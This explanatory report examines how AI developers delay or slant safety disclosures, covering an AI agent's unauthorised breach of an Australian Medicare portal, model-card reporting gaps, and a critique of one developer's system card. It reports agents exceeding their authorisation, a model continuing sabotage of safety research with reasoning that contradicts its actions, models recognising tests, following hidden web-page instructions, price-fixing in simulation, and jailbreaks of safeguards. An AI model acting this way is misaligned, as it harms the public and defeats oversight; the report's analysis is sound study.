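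OpenAI sent the notice to an inbox where members of the public report security problems, which added a little more delay. Staff at Services Australia opened the email about 36 hours later in a daily check. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister when the news broke, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman didn't mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it.

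Australian officials were at least partly responsible for the last 14 days of the delay. They rated the incident as low impact, and the minister's staff told the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Officials had a good reason to keep quiet while the portal was online, because publicity could have attracted other attackers. They had less reason after September 15, though they were still checking logs and repairing the code. The government eventually announced the breach (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

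OpenAI has since admitted fault for both the breach and the delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, the company apologised and wrote that it "should have handled our response better". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to the parliamentary inquiry on October 6.

By September 18, OpenAI had also begun to set itself deadlines, according to news reports that an Australian official cited. It promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The 12-day limit would have required it to publish the Medicare breach by August 28. OpenAI could argue that the breach needed more than a minor investigation, and under the promise as reported, OpenAI decides which incidents do.

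### How common such delays are

Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company that focuses on AI, keeps a list of public incidents in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the list had 59 incidents by October 30, all from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The Medicare breach took 97 days to become public, which is longer than the median but not extraordinary. The Hugging Face attack took about five days, but the victim announced it.

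The true median is probably longer than 70 days. The list includes only incidents that are already public, so a break-in by an agent last spring that a company is still keeping secret would be missing now and would add a long delay once disclosed. The figure also combines the time taken to detect an incident with the time taken to disclose it, so it can't show how often companies knew about an incident and waited.

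Disclosures also tend to omit what other companies would need to protect themselves. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full explanation of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days is far too long, but accepted that a company may need time to fix a weakness first. Jack Nelson, head of information security at the software company Ivanti, said it may be right to contact the users of affected software before telling the public. Their advice supports separate deadlines for telling victims and telling the public, because delaying publication may protect victims but keeping them uninformed rarely helps them.

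### Effects on later risk reports

Anthropic cited incidents of this kind when it explained why its published misalignment rating had worsened in August. The company had disclosed the three breaches on July 30, so they affected the rating within weeks of disclosure. The worse rating had no obvious effect on releases, as Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for misalignment, so the company had no equivalent rating to raise. It did cancel the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model didn't meet the company's safety standards in internal tests. The Business Times reports the cancellation alongside the Australian apology but describes it as a separate matter. The coverage of the Google and Meta cases mentions no change to a risk rating.

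Both kinds of delay can leave a risk report out of date on the day it appears. In its February report, Anthropic relied on biological classifiers without knowing that they weren't running on some traffic. On September 1, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" cyber level. By then it had known for about three weeks that another of its models had broken into a government server, but it hadn't told the Australian government or the public.

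## How can a report understate a risk that it mentions?

A risk report can be up to date and free of false statements and still make a danger look smaller than the developer's evidence suggests. The developer may have tested the model only with its safeguards on, or made little effort to find out what it can do. It may have put a bad result on page 130 and described the model as well behaved in the summary. A reader usually can't tell from the report alone whether the developer did any of this on purpose.

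### Results only with safeguards on

A pre-mitigation result shows what a model could do for someone who gets around its safeguards or steals it, while a post-mitigation result shows what it does for ordinary users. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that either result can mislead without the other. They reviewed what six developers had published about models released in 2024.

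| Developer and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, with figures | Yes, with figures |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear (one sentence on weapons) | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | A brief check |
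| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Even the label "without safeguards" can mislead. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as run "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues point out that the models still refused some requests. When a model refuses a task it could have done, the refusal counts as a failure, so the model looks less capable than it is. Anthropic didn't report how often its "low-refusal" version refused.

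An invented example shows what readers lose when they get only one of the two figures. Suppose a model gives hazardous help in 60% of attempts without safeguards and in 2% with them, and its developer publishes only the 2%. If the safeguards fail in one attempt in ten, the true rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 1.8% + 6% = 7.8%,

which is nearly four times the published figure. Now take a second model that also scores 2% with safeguards but only 5% without them. If its safeguards fail equally often, its true rate is 2.3%. Both cards would contain the same number, although the first model gives hazardous help more than three times as often.

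An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 7.8% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 2% chance per attempt, that would fall to 18%.

The calculation assumes that 2% is the rate while the safeguards are working. If the testers' figure already includes some failures, adding them would count them twice. But tests of working safeguards can't reveal a failure like the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers.

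Bowen and colleagues argue that a model's refusal rate is useful even when its developer has shown that the model can't do something dangerous, because if a harmless model agrees to everything, a more capable successor may do the same. Some people think the developer needn't also show that the model refuses, since one convincing argument for safety is enough. Bowen and colleagues also accept that a company may have to build a version without safeguards for testing. Because that version could be stolen, they recommend restricting access to it.

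Developers' reporting has improved since 2024. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports many results both ways. However, it measured political bias only with its public system prompt, the instructions that its own app gives the model before a conversation starts. Those instructions tell the model to treat political views even-handedly. A business that builds its own product on Fable 5 writes its own instructions, so the published result may not apply to that product.

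A system prompt can have a large effect. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96% of the time with the app's system prompt and 58% without a system prompt. The gap is known because Anthropic published both figures.

### Weak attempts to draw out a capability

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities, which researchers call "elicitation". They can give it better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts. A developer that does little of this will measure less capability than its customers or attackers eventually find.

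Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is a clear example. Anthropic tested it on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR designed. According to the blog post *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, the model scored 24% and its predecessor 21%. But METR had earlier got 51% from the predecessor on the same tasks, so changing the tester made a difference of 30 points, compared with three for changing the model. METR may have used more computing time, and an attacker might not match METR's skill. Still, a developer knows its own model better than anyone, so if it gets a much lower score than an outsider does, that score is poor evidence of the model's limits.

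Reports rarely give readers enough detail to spot an understated risk. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports with STREAM, a reporting standard, and found that all the reports were weak on listing the elicitation conditions.

Elicitation is harder still if a model can tell that it is being tested. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that developers overstate the reliability of their misalignment tests, because models probably recognise the tests, testers may not draw out the models' full abilities, and a model could deliberately do badly. The June card contains some evidence for the first reason. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, showed Mythos 5 pairs of real and imitation records of a model at work and asked which was which. It was right 84% of the time, compared with 50%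 for guessing. This doesn't show that Mythos 5 behaves differently in tests, and UK AISI says it is unclear whether models can act on a suspicion that they are being tested without mentioning it.

### Tests of a different version

Developers keep changing a model until its release and often afterwards, so a test result may describe a version that nobody can buy. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI published a system card of about forty pages, with safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can choose among dated versions, such as one from August 7, 2025, but OpenAI doesn't say in the card which version it tested. The tested version may well be the one customers use, but an auditor who got a worse score couldn't tell whether OpenAI's score was wrong or the model had changed.

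Anthropic writes in the June card that its tests used the final version of the model unless it specifies otherwise. Many of the exceptions are tests run by outside organizations. UK AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 for hacking ability and a pre-release version for misalignment. Testing an earlier version can make the final model look better or worse than it is. Early users of Mythos 5 complained more about earlier versions breaking explicit rules than about later ones doing so, so later training may have fixed part of the problem.

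Tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards had a bigger mismatch. Anthropic offered rewards for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. People made about 100,000 attempts in the public contest, but on an older model, Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar but, as Anthropic acknowledges, "not identical". They found no jailbreak that worked on most tasks and only two that worked on a single task. In a private contest on Fable 5 itself, all 2,000 attempts failed.

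UK AISI tested the safeguards that Anthropic launched. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about hacking, and after about two more days it could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row. It had not managed to extract a complete long attack, and it warned against measuring the safeguards' strength by the time it took. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic concludes that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That may be true of a complete attack, but it is a generous description of safeguards that UK AISI partly broke within hours. Someone who read only the summary also wouldn't know that UK AISI was still testing them at release.

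### No threshold set in advance

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often report that their models do well on dangerous tasks, especially in biology and hacking, but usually don't explain why those results indicate safety, according to the post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* found that Anthropic had linked a score to a dangerous capability for only one of its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's software skills. According to the post, even that threshold is too high because Anthropic counted only the model's first attempt at each task. Someone who wants to misuse a model can usually run it again. Also according to the post, OpenAI's results for its o3 model suggest dangerous biological capabilities, or at least don't rule them out.

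An experiment by Bowen and colleagues shows how much the threshold matters. They gave four models about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry to estimate what the models knew. They then rewrote some as open requests for dangerous help and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
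| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If an accuracy above 60% is unacceptable, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, and OpenAI has to guard o1 closely against theft. If the limit is 80%, all four models are acceptable, though GPT-4o's compliance is still a bad sign for its successors. Nothing in the data favours either limit. A company that chose between them after seeing the table could reach whichever conclusion suited it. (With only 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% is two answers, so the last column can't rank the three more careful models.)

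A report can also give a threshold that readers can't apply. Anthropic's "Tier 2" for harmful manipulation covers models that can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. For the June card, Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5 with reduced safety training on two simulated campaigns. The model met 67% of the success criteria in a campaign to discourage voters and 47% in one to inflame social divisions. Anthropic concluded that the model was below Tier 2 but didn't say what score would have reached it. If Anthropic had published the range of scores it associates with Tier 2, readers could have judged both this result and the Mythos 5.1 result that Anthropic later called inconclusive.

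### No margin of error

Every test uses a limited number of tasks, so some of the difference between two scores is luck. The June card includes margins of error for most of the chat tests but not for several tests of Mythos 5 as an agent. In one of these, the model had 112 opportunities to carry out a harmful task on a computer, such as collecting data about people without permission. It refused 85.7% of the time, compared with 81.7% for Opus 4.8 and 93.8% for Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

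With 112 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 85.7% is roughly 6.5 points either way. The lead over Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance, while the larger gap to Mythos Preview is less likely to be. Anthropic highlights the best score in the table and notes that the highlighting ignores the margin of error, but it doesn't give the margin. It does better elsewhere in the card, where attacks succeeded in 8 of 40 coding scenarios without extra safeguards and 11 with them. There, Anthropic added a statistical test showing that chance could easily explain the increase.

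A margin of error doesn't protect readers from selective reporting, though. Suppose, in an invented case, that a developer runs five equally good tests of how often a model deceives its users. The true rate is 20%, and each test has a standard error of 4 points, so its result typically lands within about 4 points of the truth. The developer publishes only the lowest result. On average, the lowest of five such results is 1.16 standard errors below the truth:

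20 − 1.16 × 4 ≈ 15.4%.

| What the developer publishes | Average published rate |
|---|---|
| The average of all five tests | 20% |
| One test, chosen before seeing any results | 20% |
| The lowest of two tests | 17.7% |
| The lowest of five tests | 15.4% |
| The lowest of ten tests | 13.8% |

The published test would be genuine, and a correctly calculated margin of about 8 points would give a range from 7% to 23%, which includes the true rate. Nothing in the report would look wrong. The error also grows with the number of tests, so a developer that runs more tests and picks the best result misleads its readers more than one that runs fewer. A reader would have to know how many tests the developer ran to detect this.

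### A bad result under a reassuring summary

A developer can publish every result and still choose which ones to put in the summary. In July 2026, researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, accused Anthropic of doing this in its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISS published its main findings in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which gives the full report's title as *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*.

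The team, led by Michael Riegler, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and looked at how open and how easy to verify each one was. It didn't test the models. Simula calls the card's treatment of three safety regressions the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows. The card reports all three, but Simula thinks Anthropic gives them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The figures below come from the card.

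| Regression | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | In the executive summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues sabotaging safety research once sabotage has begun | 14% | 2% | 1% | No |
| Follows an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page, with the safeguards then in use | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | No |
| Responds appropriately in long conversations about self-harm, without a system prompt | 54% | 70% | 61% | Yes |

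Simula is right that the summary omits the sabotage result, but its own description of the result leaves out how the test was set up. Simula writes that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. That ratio, 14% to 2%, applies only when UK AISI gave the model a record in which an AI agent had already started the sabotage. When Mythos 5 started from scratch, it never sabotaged anything. UK AISI doubts that models will often meet this artificial situation in practice, but it calls the increase "noteworthy" because a model that starts to misbehave by accident might carry on. When Mythos 5 carried on and the record included reasoning, its stated reasoning didn't match its actions 69% of the time.

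Anthropic mentions the finding in a list of key results about a hundred pages into the card and adds that it doesn't consider the behaviour "fully novel or actively dangerous". Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, described misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". That is accurate for Anthropic's own automated assessment, but UK AISI had found a rate 14 times that of Opus 4.8 on one specific measure.

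The hidden-instructions result is a stronger example of what Simula describes. Anthropic opens that part of the card by calling Fable 5, which shares its core model with Mythos 5, "our most robust generally-available model". The claim holds for three of the four tests, in which Mythos 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8. In the fourth, on web browsing, attacks succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8, which was also generally available. The executive summary covers the three good tests and omits the fourth. Anthropic had built better safeguards that stopped every browsing attack in the test, but was still planning to introduce them when it published the card.

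Simula's complaint is weakest on self-harm. Anthropic's executive summary mentions "some regressions" and says that changes to the app's system prompt largely dealt with them. The figures for Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview have margins of error of 13 or 14 points, so the decline may be partly chance, although Anthropic's experts also judged the new model's handling slightly weaker overall. The summary could still falsely reassure a company that runs a counselling service on the bare model. The system prompt protects only people who use Anthropic's app, so the company would get the lower rate unless it wrote similar instructions. Anthropic also found that the prompt did less to stop the model from endorsing self-harm as an effective way to cope.

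Simula's summary doesn't mention one result that supports its argument. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. In a contest against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and it described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before going ahead. Anthropic writes in the executive summary that Mythos 5 shows more aligned behaviour than other developers' models. Broader tests support this, but the price-fixing exception appears only on page 132.

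Anthropic's choice of adverbs can also soften a result. When users asked for help with malicious code, such as software for spying on someone, Mythos 5 complied in 9.75% of tests, compared with 4.6% for Mythos Preview and 4.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this as complying "slightly more frequently", which is a fair description of a difference of about five percentage points but doesn't convey that Mythos 5 complied about twice as often.

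### Simula's other findings

Simula also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest results, because those results depend on Anthropic's internal tools, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. According to the card, Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and designed the browsing test itself. Even Fable 5 is hard to test from outside, because its safeguards pass some requests to Opus 4.8, whose answers can then count toward Fable 5's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards did this on roughly 8% of tasks when the company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5 before its launch.

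Many other documents have the same weakness. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated the support for 412 claims in 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 benchmark reports. About 38% of all the claims were well supported. Among the safety claims, only 26% were well supported and 28% had no support.

Simula had two criticisms specific to Anthropic. The first is that the company stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, the overlap between training data and tests, though Simula's summary doesn't identify those details. The second is that Anthropic added a safeguard that made the model worse at some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. The safeguard applied to work on building frontier AI models, which Anthropic worries about speeding up. The second criticism seems fair for the first version of the card but was out of date by July. On June 11, two days after publication,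 Anthropic revised the card, and noted the change in a changelog, to describe a replacement safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model and, in Anthropic's apps, tells the user.

Simula extends its main criticism of Anthropic to other developers. It reports comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, without giving figures in its summary, and similar problems with transparency and reproducibility in the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than either competitor about contamination and about how its models compare with others. Ranking companies by the bad news in their cards can therefore penalise those that disclose more. Simula could criticise where Anthropic placed UK AISI's 14% figure because Anthropic had printed UK AISI's findings, including the unflattering ones.

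Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to Simula publicly. Before publication, however, it had tried to check the card for this kind of problem by giving Mythos Preview access to many of its internal discussions and having the model compare them with a near-final draft of the alignment section. The resulting review called the section fair and noted that staff had expected some of the regressions as a side effect of other improvements, which the card doesn't explain. Anthropic published the review and said its tone was slightly warmer than the model's own list of concerns seemed to merit. The check didn't cover the executive summary or the launch post, where most readers would have formed their impression.

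Even the wording of a rating can change between summaries. In June, Anthropic described the alignment risk of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "low" in its executive summary. In July, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 card that it had assessed Fable 5's risk as "very low". The June wording made the risk look larger, if anything. But when Anthropic raised its published rating from "very low" to "low" in August, a reader who remembered only the June summary would have thought nothing had changed.

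## Is the under-reporting systematic, and what would prove it?

The executive summary of Anthropic's June card left out two results that made Mythos 5 look worse, but it also gave a higher alignment risk rating than Anthropic later said it had assigned. Omissions and mistakes in both directions make a developer's documents less informative, but not too optimistic on average. If most of them make its systems look better, people who trust the documents will expect less harm than they should.

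### Patchy and biased disclosure

Disclosure is patchy when a developer publishes some results and not others for reasons unrelated to what the results show. It is biased when the developer is more likely to withhold a bad result than a good one. Suppose developers run 100 safety tests and get good results on half of them.

| Disclosure | Good results published | Bad results published | Good results as a share of those published |
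|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Patchy | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 50% |
| Biased | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 83% |

The patchy record and the biased record each contain 30 tests and omit 70, so counting what is missing, as the transparency indexes do, can't show which one is biased.

Some of the gaps in model cards seem to vary by company. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted safety-related terms in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of these terms, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models few. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the counts. This suggests that each company has its own documentation habits and follows them for most of its models. But the counts don't show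 whether the models' safety results were good or bad, and a company could have started leaving out safety information because its results were poor.

Securities filings show a clearer pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings and tested whether chance could explain which harms the companies had warned about. They shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. If the type of harm made no difference, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. They actually warned of 62% and 1%. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet had warned of 66% of its system failures and Microsoft of 60%, but neither had warned of any of its harms to society.

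These omissions are systematic, and anyone who used the filings to judge the harm AI does would badly underestimate harms to society. But every incident in the sample is bad news, so the comparison can't show that companies hide bad results and publish good ones. The filings' focus on investors may explain most of the pattern. Companies also now warn about more kinds of harm. The share of incidents with no matching warning before or after fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though for harms to society it has stayed above 95%.

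### Why silence should reveal bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news, because a seller with good news has a reason to publish it. If this held for AI, under-reporting would be almost harmless. Suppose five developers have models that leak private data in 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of tests. Customers know these five rates but not which developer has which. Each developer knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent, but it can't lie.

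1. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, 6%, for each of them. The developers at 2% and 4% gain by publishing.
2. The three silent developers now average 8%, so the one at 6% gains by publishing.
3. The last two average 9%, so the one at 8% publishes as well.
4. Only the developer at 10% is still silent, and customers can work out its rate.

Economists call this "unraveling". It works only if customers are suspicious, but it needs no law or honesty beyond the ban on lying. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one furnace has a low lifetime cost. A suspicious customer would wonder which charts the salesman didn't show.

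The argument breaks down if customers don't know whether a developer has a result to hide. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who keep back information that would affect their company's share price, and allowed for the possibility that a manager simply doesn't have any. Suppose there are now ten developers, two at each rate, and only one of each pair has run the test. The tested developers at 2%, 4% and 6% publish. The other two stay silent among the five that never tested. The average rate of those seven is

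(2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 8 + 10) ÷ 7 = 48 ÷ 7 ≈ 6.9%.

The developers at 8% and 10% would look worse if they published, so they don't, and the unraveling stops. The published rates average 4%, while the average across all ten developers is 6%. Customers who do this arithmetic are right on average, but they can't tell the two developers withholding results from the five that have none. They therefore also suspect an honest developer that has a low rate but hasn't tested for it.

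AI is much closer to Dye's case than to the example of five developers who had all tested. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for most of the Chinese releases it counted, and outsiders generally don't know which of those models had been tested privately. If developers had to list the tests they had run, even without the results, withholding the results of a listed test would look suspicious, and the unraveling could start again.

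Customers are the other weak point. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple laboratory game in which senders could choose whether to tell receivers what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

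A fairly small amount of trust is enough to stop the unraveling. Suppose all five developers in the example have tested, and half of their customers assume 6% for any developer that stays silent. The other half reason correctly and assume 9% once only two developers are still silent. Customers then assume 7.5% on average, so the developer at 8% looks better if it stays silent. AI customers are also unlikely to get the feedback that made receivers more careful, because a person who uses a chatbot every day will probably never find out how often it leaks other people's data. A column on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

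### Motives on each side

Competitors can use a developer's bad test results to win customers, and a written warning about a danger may be used in a lawsuit as evidence that the company knew. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, an AI browsing assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes turned aggressive and even threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Casper and colleagues think a report would have helped other researchers substantially and that Microsoft didn't publish one because doing so wasn't in its public relations interests. That motive is plausible, but they infer it from Microsoft's silence and don't cite any internal document that shows it.

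Selling shares gives a company reasons both to disclose bad news and to withhold it. Bad news can lower the share price, but US law punishes misleading half-truths, and a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. General warnings give some legal protection without drawing attention to any particular failure. Allmendinger and colleagues found 845 cases in which a company's filings covered the type of risk both before and after an incident. In 45% of these, the company left the relevant passage unchanged afterwards, and in another 44% it made changes that added nothing about that risk. They also cite research which found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk, so early disclosure may be in a company's financial interest.

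Reputation, recruitment and the law give developers reasons to disclose. If outsiders catch a developer hiding one result, they have reason to doubt its good results too. Researchers who care about safety may avoid a secretive employer, or leave and speak publicly. A developer that has to give its results to the European AI Office takes a bigger risk if it tells the public something different.

A developer's incentive to hide a bad result depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the result would cost the developer 10 million dollars in sales if it published it, and 40 million if someone else exposed it later. A developer that cared only about money would hide the result whenever it put the chance of exposure below 25%. A company whose servers are attacked may notice, but usually nobody outside the developer sees a disappointing internal test. If developers do respond to these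 incentives, their disclosures should be more biased about test results, which outsiders are least able to check, than about incidents.

### Good reasons to withhold results

Some omissions are justified. To protect the public, a developer shouldn't publish the prompts that get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, or describe a flaw in a government website before the agency has fixed it. It may also have trade secrets, such as how it trained a model, that it has no duty to share with competitors.

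These reasons affect the record differently. A developer that protects its training methods will do so whether its safety results are good or bad, so this kind of secrecy makes disclosure patchy. It also makes silence weaker evidence of bad results, because a silent developer may have good results that would be expensive to prove.

But a company can interpret "trade secret" very broadly. Dye, in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defines proprietary information as anything whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. A recipe that a rival could copy meets this definition, but so does a high failure rate that would put off customers. A rule that lets developers remove anything "commercially sensitive" should cover the recipe but not the failure rate. Otherwise it lets them hide results that customers need.

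Security concerns lead developers to withhold mostly bad results, because successful attacks are less safe to describe than failed ones. Even if every developer acted in good faith, publishing only the failed attacks would make safeguards look stronger than they are. Developers can mostly avoid this by reporting the result without the method. For example, they can say that testers broke a safeguard within a few hours without printing what the testers typed.

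### The charge that developers exaggerate danger

Some critics of the industry believe that developers exaggerate the danger of their models rather than under-report it, because a dangerous model sounds powerful and powerful models attract customers and investors. Developers' larger claims are hard to check. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is "not meaningful" because no past data exist to calibrate the predictions. If they are right, a company could publish an alarming or reassuring estimate with little risk of being proved wrong.

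The charge of exaggeration is more convincing for dangers that come from a model's skill than for those that come from its unreliability. A developer that warns that its model can break into well-defended networks is also telling security companies that the model is very good at their work. It gains no such advantage by announcing that the model follows instructions hidden in web pages, or that it handles conversations about suicide worse than an older model did. A developer could therefore exaggerate the first kind of danger and play down the second, so the charges of exaggeration and under-reporting don't contradict each other.

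Even for skill, some evidence counts against the claim that developers exaggerate. Developers have accompanied their warnings with measures that hurt their own products, which they would be unlikely to do just for publicity. Anthropic's biological safeguards block some legitimate research, and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Independent testing also provides some evidence. When Anthropic and METR gave one model the same AI research tasks, METR's score was more than twice Anthropic's, whereas an exaggerating developer should report higher scores on dangerous skills than independent testers can reproduce. Anthropic had understated what its model could do in this case, though one model and one set of tasks can't settle the question.

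### How researchers proved bias in antidepressant trials

A study from medicine shows how biased disclosure can be proved. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared what drug companies had told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what doctors could read in journals. The FDA's files were a good yardstick because companies had to register every trial they meant to use in an application and set out its methods in advance. They then had to report the results by those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians analysed themselves.

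The team found 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for an article on each trial. If they found none, they wrote to ask the company whether one existed.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | — | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
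| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who had read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive (48 of 51), when the true figure was 51% (38 of 74). Unpublished trials account for about half of this gap. If journals had published the same 51 trials but described each as the FDA did, 73% (37 of 51) would have looked positive. The rest of the gap comes from 11 trials whose articles presented a positive finding as if it were the main one. Nine of those articles omitted the disappointing result on the measure the company had originally chosen, and two gave it less prominence.

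Turner and colleagues also ruled out trial size as an innocent explanation. The published and unpublished trials were almost the same size, with medians of 153 and 146 patients, so the pattern can't be explained by small trials failing more often and journals preferring large ones. The drugs did beat a placebo in the full set of trials, but the published articles made their average effect look 32% larger than it was.

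Turner and colleagues proved the bias but couldn't tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit articles, journals had rejected them, or both. Doctors were equally misled either way. A similar study of AI would not need to show that anyone meant to deceive.

The method can also measure change. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). Reporting was still biased, but less so than for the older drugs, for which journals had accurately reported 11% of negative trials.

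### What AI offers instead

To repeat this study for AI, someone would have to compare a developer's published documents with a full list of its tests, preferably made before anyone knew the results. The European AI Office comes closest to the FDA's position, since signatories of the Code must give it all their evaluation results that bear on systemic risk. It could count how many good results and how many bad ones were published. But unless developers also register their tests in advance, a test they started and then dropped might be missing from both the Office's records and the published documents.

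Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of this kind. The closest is the review of the June card, in which Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare internal and public material. But the company was reviewing itself with its own model, and the review covered only one section of that card. The messages that the Australian government released about the Medicare breach show part of what OpenAI told officials before the public knew, but they concern a single incident and came out only because of a scandal.

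Leaks, court records and whistleblowers can reveal results that no outside test would find, including results for models that a company never released. But each provides a very unrepresentative sample. A person who leaks documents will choose the alarming ones. Court records cover companies that have been sued, and a settlement can end a case before the files become public. A whistleblower may know the work of only one team. A leaked memo showing that a developer had hidden a bad result would prove that case of selective reporting. To show that the developer was biased in general, one would also need to know how many good results it had left unpublished.

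Independent retests are better suited to finding a general bias because outsiders can choose what to test. A laboratory could pick ten published safety results at random and repeat the tests under the same conditions. If the developers' errors were honest, about half the retests should come out worse than the published figures. The chance of all ten coming out worse would be 1 in 1,024, so that result would be strong evidence of bias. Eight or more would be much weaker evidence, because that would happen by luck about 5% of the time. The laboratory would have to choose at random because results chosen for looking suspicious would prove little about the rest.

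A retest like this can catch flattering scores, but not tests that a developer never published. For those, outsiders could take tests that appear in one system card but not the next and run them on the newer model. If models did consistently worse on the dropped tests than on those the developers kept, that would be hard to explain by patchy record-keeping. This would work only for tests whose materials are public and for models that outsiders can use, which rules out many of the most sensitive results.

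### Estimating how many incidents nobody has listed

Statisticians can estimate how many incidents are missing, even when no complete record exists, with a method called capture-recapture. The name comes from biologists, who mark some of the fish in a lake and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites medical uses, such as a study that used Medicare data to estimate how many cases a cancer registry had missed.

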